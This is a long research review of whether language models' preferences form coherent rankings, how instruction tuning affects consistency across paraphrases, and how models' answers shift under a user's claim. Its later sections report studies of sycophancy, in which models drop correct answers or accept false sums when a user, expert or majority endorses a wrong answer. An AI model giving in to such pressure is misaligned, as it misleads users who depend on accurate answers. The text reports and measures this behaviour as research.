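Preferences, unlike factual beliefs, usually can't be correct or incorrect, but they can still conflict. If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak, no ranking of the three fits all its choices. Preferences without such cycles are called transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent between them.

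Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that both properties emerge as models grow. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering "A" or "B". They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

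They then looked for a single ranking that would explain these probabilities. Their statistical model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x), which measures how much the language model values it, and a variance σ²(x), which allows for unsteady choices:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference in utility into a probability. More capable models made more decisive choices, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices on new pairs more accurately. Cycles became rarer, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. Preferences about gambles also became more coherent, with the utility of a gamble coming closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes.

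"Scale" in these results largely means capability, because Mazeika and colleagues plotted decisiveness and cycles against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They tested chat models that had been through post-training, so the trend could come from pretraining, post-training or both.

The rise in decisiveness and the fall in cycles may have the same cause. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking and follows it in each choice with probability q, independently of its other choices. The chance of a cycle among three outcomes is then q(1 − q). This is 25% if the model chooses at random, 9% if it follows its ranking 90% of the time, and about 1% at 99%. A larger model could therefore produce far fewer cycles by choosing less randomly, without having a better-organised set of values.

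A bias toward one answer position could have a similar effect. If a small model always answered "A", averaging over both orders would give a probability of 50% for every pair. The model would then appear to produce many cycles, even though its answers reveal no preferences that could conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that these order effects became rarer in larger models, which may explain part of the trend in transitivity.

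Among newer models, size seems to matter less for how well a ranking fits their choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. Fitted utilities predicted 93.6% of new choices for Qwen3.5-9B and 93.4% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The best result was 95.6%, so this test does little to distinguish the models.

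### What forced choices can hide

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot answer that it has no preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when they gave a model the option of indifference. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

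"Equal preference" is compatible with a complete ranking, which may contain ties, but "depends" suggests that the model has no ranking of the two outcomes without more information. Some models, including Qwen3-8B, mostly chose "depends", so even if they chose decisively when forced to pick one outcome, that would be poor evidence that their preferences are complete.

Mazeika and colleagues respond to part of this objection by treating order effects as a way models express indifference. If a model picks "A" whichever option is listed first, they average its answers into a 50–50 preference. Across many models, this averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting new choices. This supports averaging, but it doesn't show that a model that always picks "A" is indifferent, because removing a position bias could improve the fit whatever caused the bias.

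The researchers also gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini superficially different versions of the questions, changing the language, spelling, phrasing or option labels, or putting the question inside a long software task. Each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions, so the rankings are unlikely to be artefacts of one prompt. But none of the versions offered a neutral answer, and results from two fairly capable models don't show whether the trend across sizes would hold under the same changes.

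The objection weakens the evidence for completeness more than the evidence for transitivity. Forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference, but doesn't by itself make hundreds of choices fit one ranking. Repeating the full comparison with a neutral option would show how much of the trend depends on the forced-choice format.

### A stricter test within one family

Preferences that fit one ranking well may not do so when the outcomes change slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that if a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They kept 100 of these "ladders" after checks by people and another model, then compared each version with 30 unrelated statements.

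A model passes for one ladder and one statement if its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never falls from one version to the next. The study includes three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, shown here without reasoning:

| GPT-5.4 model | Picks the better of two versions | Choice rate never falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 95.8% | 25.3% |
| Mini | 98.4% | 54.1% |
| Standard | 99.0% | 41.3% |

Larger models were slightly more likely to pick the better of two versions when they saw both side by side. When models compared the versions separately with other statements, coherence did not rise steadily with size. Mini did better than the standard model, and it still led with reasoning switched on, by 74.3% to 58.6%. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge with scale, though they acknowledge that distillation makes the effect of size hard to isolate. If OpenAI trained Mini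 on a larger model's outputs, that training may have made its choices more regular.

The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence. A model fails if its choice rate dips slightly even once across the seven versions, but passes if it ignores the improvements and chooses at the same rate every time. Without reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 76.0% of the time, but its choice rates were often flat, with a statistically clear trend in only 63.5% of comparisons. GPT-5.4 Nano passed far less often but had a clear trend in 86.1%. Flat choice rates don't explain why Mini passed more often than the standard model, because Mini also had clear trends more often, at 82.3% against 77.2%.

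GPT-5.4 Mini's results clearly show the difference between the tests. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities predicted 94.3% of its new choices. A ranking can predict most choices but fail to predict the small reversals that appear when outcomes differ by one step. The evidence that coherence rises with capability comes mainly from the more lenient test.

### When no single ranking fits

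Two other studies show that deviations from a single ranking can be systematic. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical estimates of people's preferences for flights, apartments and hotels, such as the price a person would pay. They found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. The models were estimating other people's preferences, so a model could have coherent preferences of its own and still fail the test.

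Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models on jokes, moral dilemmas and two factual questions: which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. They used a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, and its choices come from a single ranking with random noise, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models violated this condition more than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

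Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several internally consistent rankings. They estimated statistically how many rankings were needed to explain each model's choices, and found no clear pattern by size. For city populations, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B needed one, while Olmo 3 7B needed almost five. For half-lives, Olmo 3 7B needed one and the larger Qwen 3.6 35B needed about three, although the Qwen estimate is unreliable because the fitting procedure did not converge properly. A mix of rankings cannot fully explain the violations of the condition, because some models violated it on tasks where the analysis found only one ranking.

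## Instruction tuning and sensitivity to wording

Instruction tuning made early open models somewhat more consistent across paraphrases, but on factual questions the gain was small and depended on the training data. In tests that compare probabilities instead of chosen answers, tuned models often shift more than their base models when the wording changes. Much of this disagreement arises because the tests measure different things.

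### What the training examples could teach

An instruction dataset contains many requests that call for the same answer. One example might ask for the capital of Australia and another for the city where Australia's parliament sits, both with the response Canberra. Training raises the probability of that response after each wording. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (Fierro, Li and Søgaard, 2024) suggests that a model could learn from such data to treat equivalent inputs alike, including wordings that were not in the training data.

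The examples might instead mainly teach a format. Lin and colleagues, cited by Fierro and colleagues, found that instruction tuning mostly changed a model's stylistic words and concluded that it primarily teaches the model to talk like an assistant. A model that has learned to reply with one letter or a short phrase would look more consistent because more of its responses would fit the expected form. Example conversations could teach other habits, such as backing down when a user objects, which a paraphrase test would not detect.

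If the gain depends on format, it should be largest on tasks whose format is unfamiliar to a base model, such as multiple-choice questions, and small on tasks that only require finishing a sentence.

### Ten datasets and one base model

Fierro and colleagues compared the base model LLaMA-7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different instruction dataset. The datasets ranged in size from 15,000 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks to 210,000 that ChatGPT generated by conversing with itself.

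They first examined the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for a text. They measured how similar these were for paraphrases, then subtracted the average similarity for texts with different meanings, because some models give all texts similar representations.

The other tests used the models' answers:

- ParaRel, the fill-in-the-blank test described earlier, measured factual consistency.
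- On MMLU, the researchers compared accuracy under three versions of the instruction. The "spread" is the gap between the best and worst.
- BECEL covers classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained every model on each task first, then checked whether its label stayed the same under paraphrase and changed under negation.

| Test | LLaMA-7B | Ten tuned models | Better than LLaMA-7B |
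|---|---|---|---|
| Representation gap, MRPC sentences | 0.010 | 0.014–0.045 | 10 |
| Representation gap, TaPaCo sentences | 0.140 | 0.108–0.308 | 8 |
| Representation gap, ParaRel | 0.474 | 0.513–0.629 | 10 |
| MMLU spread, in points (lower is better) | 1.6 | 0.2–1.1 | 10 |
| ParaRel consistency | 81.9% | 80.5–84.8% | 8 |
| BECEL, paraphrase | 84.7% | 84.8–89.4% | 10 |
| BECEL, negation | 42.3% | 42.8–51.9% | 10 |

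The MMLU result is consistent with the models having learned a format. LLaMA-7B scored 31% on these four-option questions, not far above guessing, and the tuned models scored 34–45%. On ParaRel, the average gain was only 1.4 points, the same as the standard deviation of LLaMA-7B's score across prompts. Six of the ten models improved by more than that. Their accuracy stayed within 1.5 points of LLaMA-7B's, so higher accuracy explains little of their gain, unlike most of the improvements that come with size.

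More distinct representations did not reliably lead to more consistent answers. The model tuned on chain-of-thought examples had the second-largest ParaRel gap but no gain in ParaRel consistency. The model tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, had the smallest gap of the ten on all three datasets, but its consistency rose by 1.9 points.

Fierro and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the ParaRel gains. All ten tuned models recalled more facts associated with the subject, but this made their answers more consistent only when the later layers still extracted the right fact reliably. ParaRel's paraphrases vary the words for the relation, such as "was born in" and "is originally from". The researchers found no evidence that the layers that encode the relation separated paraphrases from other texts more clearly after tuning, as they should have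 if the models had learned to recognise equivalent wordings. At least on ParaRel, then, better recall is a more likely explanation for the gains than better recognition of paraphrases.

Results from two other model families were mixed. Flan-T5-XL was more consistent on ParaRel than its base model (80.1% against 75.5%), but Falcon-7B-Instruct was less consistent than Falcon-7B (72.2% against 76.2%). Accuracy was also higher for Flan-T5-XL and lower for Falcon-7B-Instruct than for their base models, and the researchers suspect that their prompts did not suit the tuned Falcon model.

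### Equal accuracy, different answers

A model's accuracy can stay the same under rewording while many of its individual answers change, as the Qwen3 results showed. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) therefore compared individual predictions in *Mind the instructions*. They tested LLaMA at four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, along with Alpaca versions of the same models, tuned on examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The models had to decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers put the same questions into 15 instruction templates and measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1.

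Agreement across templates rose with model size and was higher for Alpaca than for LLaMA. Templates with higher accuracy generally agreed more with the others, but two groups of accurate templates produced very different predictions. Part of this disagreement may come from the answer options rather than the question, because one template asked for "yes, no, or maybe" and another for "true, false, or inconclusive".

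Tuning also improved accuracy in these experiments, which could account for some of the higher agreement. Weber and colleagues tried to limit this effect by comparing each pair of conditions only on questions that the model got right in at least one of them. But if the answers in the two conditions are independent and each is right with probability p, both are right on p/(2 − p) of these questions. This is 25% at 40% accuracy and 43% at 60%, so agreement still rises with accuracy.

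The same researchers turned the experiment into a benchmark, *The ICL Consistency Test* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023), which varies the instructions and solved examples in the prompt across 96 combinations. Changing any one factor altered every model's predictions, and the highest κ was 0.75. Alpaca models were again more consistent on average than the base models. Consistency increased with size among the Alpaca models but not among the base models. However, small base models tended to repeat one label, which the researchers think may have inflated their scores.

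### Stable answers and stable probabilities

All these tests except the one on representations measure only which answer a model chooses, or whether that answer is right. A model also assigns a probability to each option. A large shift in these probabilities can leave the choice unchanged, and a small shift can change it. The table shows this for a question with two options, A and B. Divergence here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they differ more.

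| Model | P(A), first wording | P(A), second wording | Same choice? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost undecided | 51% | 49% | No | 0.0008 |
| Confident, then less so | 99% | 60% | Yes | 0.46 |
| Slight preference | 55% | 52% | Yes | 0.002 |
| Same preference, sharpened | 88% | 69% | Yes | 0.10 |

The last row multiplies the log-odds of A in the row above, ln(P(A)/P(B)), by ten. The model still chooses A both times, but the divergence is more than 50 times larger. Post-training often makes probabilities more extreme, which can increase divergence without making any answer less stable, because the preferred answer's margin also grows.

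This complicates a result that seems to contradict the earlier studies. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) gave models sentences from medical abstracts and asked them to pick, from four options, the kind of causal claim each sentence makes. They paraphrased each sentence with GPT-4o-mini and compared the models' probabilities across the versions. The models included Pythia and its instruction-tuned version, Dolly. In this table, entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, up to 1.39 for a uniform guess. Rank correlation measures how well the model kept the options in the same order of preference across versions.

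| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | Divergence | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 1.32 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 0.91 | 1.14 | 0.02 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 1.32 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 0.53 | 2.38 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.8% | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues interpret the higher divergence of larger and instruction-tuned models as greater sensitivity to paraphrasing. Among the Pythia models, divergence rose only slightly with size, from 0.11 at 1.4 billion parameters to 0.14 at 12 billion. Dolly diverged much more than Pythia, but Pythia's answers were close to a uniform guess, and two nearly uniform distributions cannot diverge much. Pythia's preferences were no more stable than Dolly's, since the rank correlations were all about zero. Dolly seems to have guessed as poorly as Pythia but with more confidence. Qwen had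 four times Pythia 7B's divergence but a much steadier order of preference. The researchers count Qwen as instruction-tuned but call it "qwen-7b-base", so it is doubtful evidence about tuning.

The correlations may not be reliable either. According to the paper, models chose the same wrong answer across most paraphrases on 60–75% of questions, which should produce clearly positive correlations. One possible explanation is that the researchers, who randomised the order of the options, compared probabilities by position in the list instead of by content.

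Other probability-based tests used tasks that the models could do better. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, took the response y that a model gave to one wording, x₁, and measured how its probability changed after another wording, x₂:

change = |log P(y given x₂) − log P(y given x₁)| / number of tokens in y

Their index averages this over all pairs of wordings, so a model that gives identical responses can still count as sensitive. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On paraphrases of open-ended requests, the index rose after post-training for all four models, from 0.25 to 0.66 for Llama 2 and from 0.24 to 0.30 for Mistral. On multiple-choice questions, it fell slightly for Llama 2, rose slightly for Llama 3 and Mistral, and rose from 0.19 to 0.83 for OLMo.

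When Chatterjee and colleagues changed the template of an open-ended request instead of its wording, the index fell in three pairs and stayed the same in the fourth. That fits the idea that post-training teaches a standard way of responding. They call the models instruction-tuned, but the Llama versions had also been preference-tuned, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the supervised stage.

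*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used the same index to compare methods of supervised instruction tuning. The standard method trains a model to predict only the response, not the user's prompt. Models tuned this way were often more sensitive to wording than their base models, and Llama-3-8B was more sensitive with every training dataset. Supervised tuning can therefore raise the index without any preference tuning. Giving the response tokens less weight in training reduced sensitivity, perhaps partly because it produces less extreme probabilities.

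### A test on newer models

LLaMA and Alpaca are now several generations old. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) tested the more recent Qwen3 models, but trained them only to judge whether a passage answers a search query, which is much narrower than general instruction tuning. Choi used 10,000 training examples with one fixed instruction, then measured how much the models' performance varied across unseen paraphrases of that instruction.

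At 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, training reduced this variation by 54–71%. At 8 billion, where the variation was already much lower, training made no reliable difference, but the result depended on which instruction Choi used for training. The reductions show that a model can become less sensitive to phrasing without training on many phrasings. Learning the task well may be enough. But Choi measured variation in performance, which, like the MMLU spread, can miss changes in individual answers.

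The result also depended on the scoring method. On a shopping task, Qwen3-8B appeared to become more sensitive to wording after training when it wrote its answer freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels. Accuracy was similar with both methods, and over 99.8% of the freely written answers were valid labels, so formatting errors can't explain the difference.

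### What can be credited to instruction tuning

Fierro and colleagues also gave the base model and the tuned models different prompts. LLaMA-7B completed sentences that began with phrases such as "Everyone knows that", while the tuned models got an instruction in a chat format. Part of the difference in consistency may therefore come from the prompts. However, giving every model the same prompt can put tuned models at a disadvantage, because they were trained on a different format. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges this problem and retests 21 tuned models with their own chat templates. Testing both kinds of model in both formats would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of training.

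The ten tuned models can be compared with each other more safely, because they had the same base model, training method and prompt format. Their ParaRel consistency differed by up to 4.3 points, three times the average gain over LLaMA-7B, so the choice of dataset mattered more than whether the model had been tuned. All five datasets that contained responses written by OpenAI's models produced gains larger than 1.4 points, compared with only one of the other five. With ten models and such small differences this could be chance, but some of the benefit may come from imitating a more capable model. Alpaca may have benefited in the same way, because its training responses also came from an OpenAI model.

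The Olmo 3 checkpoints would allow a cleaner test. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 of them, all with 7 billion parameters, on how varied their outputs are. It also tests the Think models with their reasoning traces suppressed, to separate the effect of the changed weights from that of writing a trace. The same approach would work for testing consistency across paraphrases. However, the supervised stage of Olmo 3 Think used about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, so even this comparison would mix the effect of learning to follow instructions with that of learning to write long reasoning.

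## How firmly an answer is held and how far a user's claim moves it

When a user adds a wrong claim to a factual question, larger post-trained models usually keep more of their correct answers than their base models do. The main reason is that they favor their own answers more strongly before the claim is added, which also makes their wrong answers harder to correct. There is little sign that they give the claim less weight. Most experiments report only how often answers change, which doesn't separate the strength of the initial preference from the effect of the claim. This has contributed to a long dispute about whether base models are sycophantic at all.

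### Margin, push and flip

Suppose a model prefers answer a, and a user claims that the answer is b. The margin, or lead before the claim, is then:

margin = log P(a) − log P(b)

The push, or lead lost to the claim, is:

push = margin before the claim − margin after the claim

The claimed answer becomes more likely than the model's own when the push exceeds the margin. Both are measured in natural-log units called logits, and each logit multiplies the odds of a against b by about 2.7. The table shows two cases, each with only two possible answers.

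| | Margin | Push | Margin after claim | P(a) before | P(a) after | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 88% | 38% | Yes |
| Model 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 99.8% | 88% | No |

The user's claim moved Model 2 further, but Model 2 kept its answer because that answer started with a larger lead. Counting flips would wrongly make Model 2 look more resistant.

The comparison looks different in percentages, where Model 1 drops by 50 points and Model 2 by 12. Log-odds are the better scale for comparing the two because, under Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability. If a model treated "I think the answer is B" as equally strong evidence on every question, its log-odds would shift by the same amount on each one.

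With three or more options, a third answer can end up ahead of both a and b. Yao and colleagues found such cases rare.

### Which claims change the most answers

*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured both margin and push in 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question came with the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, shown in both orders to cancel any position bias. The study kept only cases where the model preferred the correct answer without pressure and had also produced it at least once in 20 free-form attempts, so every case started with a positive margin.

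They then added one of 13 kinds of social pressure. Eight of these endorsed the wrong answer:

| Who or what supports the wrong answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| An expert | 55% |
| A random person | 46% |
| The user, at four levels from very unsure to very sure | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
| A reward for giving that answer | 33% |
| Majority opinion | 21% |

The other five pressures were controls that named no answer. In four, the user only claimed an identity, such as being a child or a professor, and in the fifth, the user offered a reward without saying for what. All five produced flip rates below 1%, so a user's status has little effect unless the user also endorses an answer. The order of the pressures was similar across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.93 between a single model's order and the overall order.

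The rates are averages over many models, some very small, and the only alternative offered was always the wrong answer. They are more useful for comparing kinds of pressure than for predicting how often a current assistant would give in.

### Small and large models after post-training

De Marez and colleagues studied 23 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained model of the same size and family. They call the post-trained models "instruction-tuned", but these models went through the developer's whole post-training. For each model, they used the flip rate under whichever type of pressure changed its answers most often.

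The post-trained model was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. The advantage of post-training was statistically clear above 7 billion parameters but not reliable below that size. Among the smaller models that post-training made worse, the worst-case flip rate rose by a median of 42 percentage points, while the median improvement among those that benefited was 9 points.

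Only two of the six model families, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, switched once from harm to benefit as size increased. The other four went back and forth. Some of the reversal may come from differences in post-training instead of parameter count, because developers post-train small and large models differently, as Alibaba did with Qwen3.

### More margin, but no clear change in push

Across all matched cases, post-training reduced the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The median margin rose by 10.75 logits. The push also grew, by a median of 2.67 logits, which, taken at face value, means post-trained models respond more strongly to pressure.

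Part of both increases is only a change of scale. If training multiplied all of Model 1's log-odds by three, its margin would rise from 2 to 6 and its push from 2.5 to 7.5, and its answer would still flip. De Marez and colleagues found that margins were spread 3.9 times as widely in the post-trained models as in the base models. They corrected for this by dividing each model's figures by the standard deviation of its margins. After the correction, the gain in margin was 1.10 standard deviations. The difference in push became 0.15 standard deviations in favour of the post-trained models, which was indistinguishable from zero once they allowed for variation between model pairs.

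They argue that the raw gain of 10.75 logits is still the relevant figure for flips, because flips happen on the raw scale. But stretching alone could produce a large raw gain without preventing any flips, so the corrected gain is better evidence that post-training actually protected the models.

A higher median margin doesn't guarantee fewer flips. Post-training cut flips by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 when the pressure came from an authority, but by only 0.7 when the prompt offered a reward. The margins were the same in all three conditions because the researchers measured them before applying any pressure. Under the reward, post-trained models kept 327 answers that their base models had lost, but lost 301 that their base models had kept. Flips depend on the cases where the margin and the push are nearly equal, and the median margin gives little information about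 those cases.

Margin and push also help explain the reversal with size. The median margin grew by 2.88 logits for base models and 7.68 for post-trained ones from the smallest to the largest model in a family. Larger base models were slightly easier to push than small ones, while larger post-trained models were harder to push. In models with 2 billion parameters or fewer, post-training raised the margin only modestly and made the models more sensitive to pressure, even after the scale correction. When De Marez and colleagues simulated flips with the average differences in margin and push removed, about 80% of the interaction between size and post-training disappeared.

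The matched cases cover only 87 different questions. The average benefit of 7 points is robust to the choice of questions but not to the choice of models, because the effect is positive at some model sizes and negative at others.

### What base models already do with a claim

The comparison of base and finished models does not show which of these tendencies come from pretraining. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used four multiple-choice datasets, including 1,140 questions from MMLU. In the single-turn tests, a sentence before the question named one of the options, as in "I think the answer is B". The 40 sentences used varied in the speaker, the speaker's reliability and the strength of the claim. The researchers read the probability of each answer letter directly from the model.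 Claims made after the model has answered produce a different pattern, with a different origin in training.

Before the user made any claim, post-training had multiplied the median lead of a model's chosen answer over the second-best option by about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and dataset. The released models gave their chosen answer a median probability between 0.89 and 1. Accuracy rose much less, by at most 3 points over the base models on MMLU and 17 points on TruthfulQA.

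Yao and colleagues then sorted the questions that each model got right into five equal groups by margin. Within a model, the push from "I think the answer is X" differed between groups by at most a factor of two or three, while the margin grew several-fold. Flips became much less common as the margin grew. The models therefore behaved roughly as if the claim were evidence of fixed strength. The claim pushed post-trained models at least as much as their base models, but they flipped less often because their margins were larger.

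Base models also responded more to some sources than to others, and post-training mostly preserved the order. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons, such as a professor versus a stranger who is nearly always wrong, or a user who insists versus one who hedges. They tested each comparison on four datasets with five pairs of base and released models, for a total of 200 cases. In 196 of them, the same source had more influence before and after post-training.

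The 200 cases are not independent, because two of the released models share the Llama-3.1 base and all of them answered the same questions. In three of the ten comparisons, a real claim only had to have more effect than a bare mention of the option. The order of the sources in the middle of the ranking was less stable.

Merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", makes no claim about the answer, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, a claim from a stranger described as almost always wrong had about the same effect as a mention, and a claim from a professor or the user added only about one logit. Much of the apparent deference in base models may therefore be a response to seeing the letter.

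Post-training widened these differences in some model families. In OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, claims attributed to the professor or the user ended up two to four logits above a mere mention, while the models built on Llama-3.1 stayed close to their base model. Models discounted the unreliable stranger's claims only after post-training, and the discount was small at this size.

Yao and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on larger models, up to Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Base models had median leads of 2 to 5 logits at every size, and the 70B Llama base model had a smaller lead than the post-trained 8B model (3.5 against 5.0 logits in the plain format). The effect of a user's claim did not shrink with model size. De Marez and colleagues found that base models' leads grew more with size, but they used different questions and included models as small as 0.3 billion parameters, so both results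 can be right.

### A large margin also protects wrong answers

A margin is the lead of the model's preferred answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. If Model 2 had been wrong and the user had supplied the correct answer, the same push of 4 logits would have left the error in place. Yao and colleagues point out that the larger leads of post-trained models make their wrong answers harder to correct, just as they make right answers harder to change with bad suggestions. De Marez and colleagues could not observe this, because they kept only cases where the model started out right.

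How much of the extra margin is justified depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, 70% of them are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, so 0 is perfect.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, compared base and post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These are four of their seven pairs:

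| Model | Base accuracy | Post-trained accuracy | Base calibration error | Post-trained calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Calibration error rose about tenfold across the seven pairs, but accuracy rose in some and fell in others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Gemma-3 models' mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

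If Gemma-3-27B was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was its 48% accuracy plus its calibration error, or about 96%. That corresponds to odds of 24 to 1 for its answer against all the others combined. A calibrated model with the same accuracy would typically give odds of roughly 1 to 1. The difference is about 3.3 logits. Unless the effect of a user's claim has grown in proportion, this extra margin makes it harder for any claim, correct or wrong, to change the model's answer.

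The chat format causes some of this overconfidence, but the weight changes from post-training cause more. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six post-trained models on MMLU with and without the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Without the markers, the post-trained models' calibration error was on average 13.1 points higher than that of the base models. Adding the markers raised it by another 2.7 points.

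In a second experiment, they showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested every option, right or wrong, presenting it either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Depending on how they asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. A post-trained model thus tends to express more confidence in an answer just because the transcript attributes it to the assistant.

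It is less clear which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) reports that supervised instruction tuning harmed it considerably and that RLHF afterwards added little further harm. In the newer models that Yao and colleagues tested, leads grew during supervised tuning and continued to grow afterwards. They increased from supervised tuning to DPO in OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, and again in OLMo-2's final stage. These later increases make it doubtful that only the supervised stage matters, although a larger lead is not the same as a larger calibration error.

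De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident could make it easier to talk out of correct answers. The effect should depend on the method. Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by a constant, which shrinks the margin and the push by the same factor, so no answers change. Hu and colleagues instead averaged the weights of each base model with those of its post-trained version, which restored part of the lost calibration. For the 12B and 27B Gemma models, the best mixture was also more than 4 points more accurate than the post-trained version. Averaging could raise or lower the margin relative to the push. Giving the averaged models both correct and incorrect claims would show whether they become easier to correct without becoming easier to mislead.

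### Agreement with opinions in base models

The dispute about base models began with questions of opinion. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Perez and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2022 and found that larger models agreed more with a user's stated views. According to Yao and colleagues, the pretrained models already had this tendency, and RLHF did not introduce or remove it.

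Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on the same opinion questions about politics, philosophy and language research. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it by 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. But Yao and colleagues recount that when the blogger nostalgebraist reran the language-research questions on OpenAI's base models in 2023, they agreed with the user only slightly or not at all, and only some later, tuned models clearly agreed.

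Yao and colleagues attribute much of the wider disagreement about sycophancy to the difference between users stating a claim in the prompt and objecting later in the conversation. That difference cannot explain this part of the disagreement, because all three groups put the user's opinion in the prompt.

Differences in margin or push could also explain why OpenAI's base models and PaLM behaved differently. Wei and colleagues found that without the user's opinion, models had no overall preference for the answers that the user would have favoured. A model could still have had a strong view on each question and matched about half of the users by chance. If it had only weak views, however, even a small push would make it agree with almost everyone. OpenAI's base models may have had stronger views than PaLM, or the user's opinion may have moved them less, perhaps because they were trained on different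 text. Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Wei and colleagues also tested factual claims, using 2,500 obviously false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user gave no opinion, all but the smallest of the instruction-tuned PaLM models rejected almost every sum. When the user claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum, all the models tended to accept it. The near-perfect accuracy without a user's opinion shows that the models favored the correct answer, but not how strongly. The prompt also combined the user's agreement with a claim of expertise, and an expert's endorsement was the most effective form of pressure in later tests by De Marez and colleagues.

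Further supervised training reduced the problem. Wei and colleagues trained the models on simple claims paired with a user's opinion that had no bearing on whether the claim was true. They left out claims the model misjudged on its own, since it could not learn from those that a claim's truth is independent of the user's opinion. Agreement on the opinion questions then fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, and all but the smallest model again rejected nearly all the wrong sums. Wei and colleagues did not measure margins, so the training may have increased the models' confidence, weakened the effect of the user's opinion, or both.

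### The claim that alignment tuning causes susceptibility

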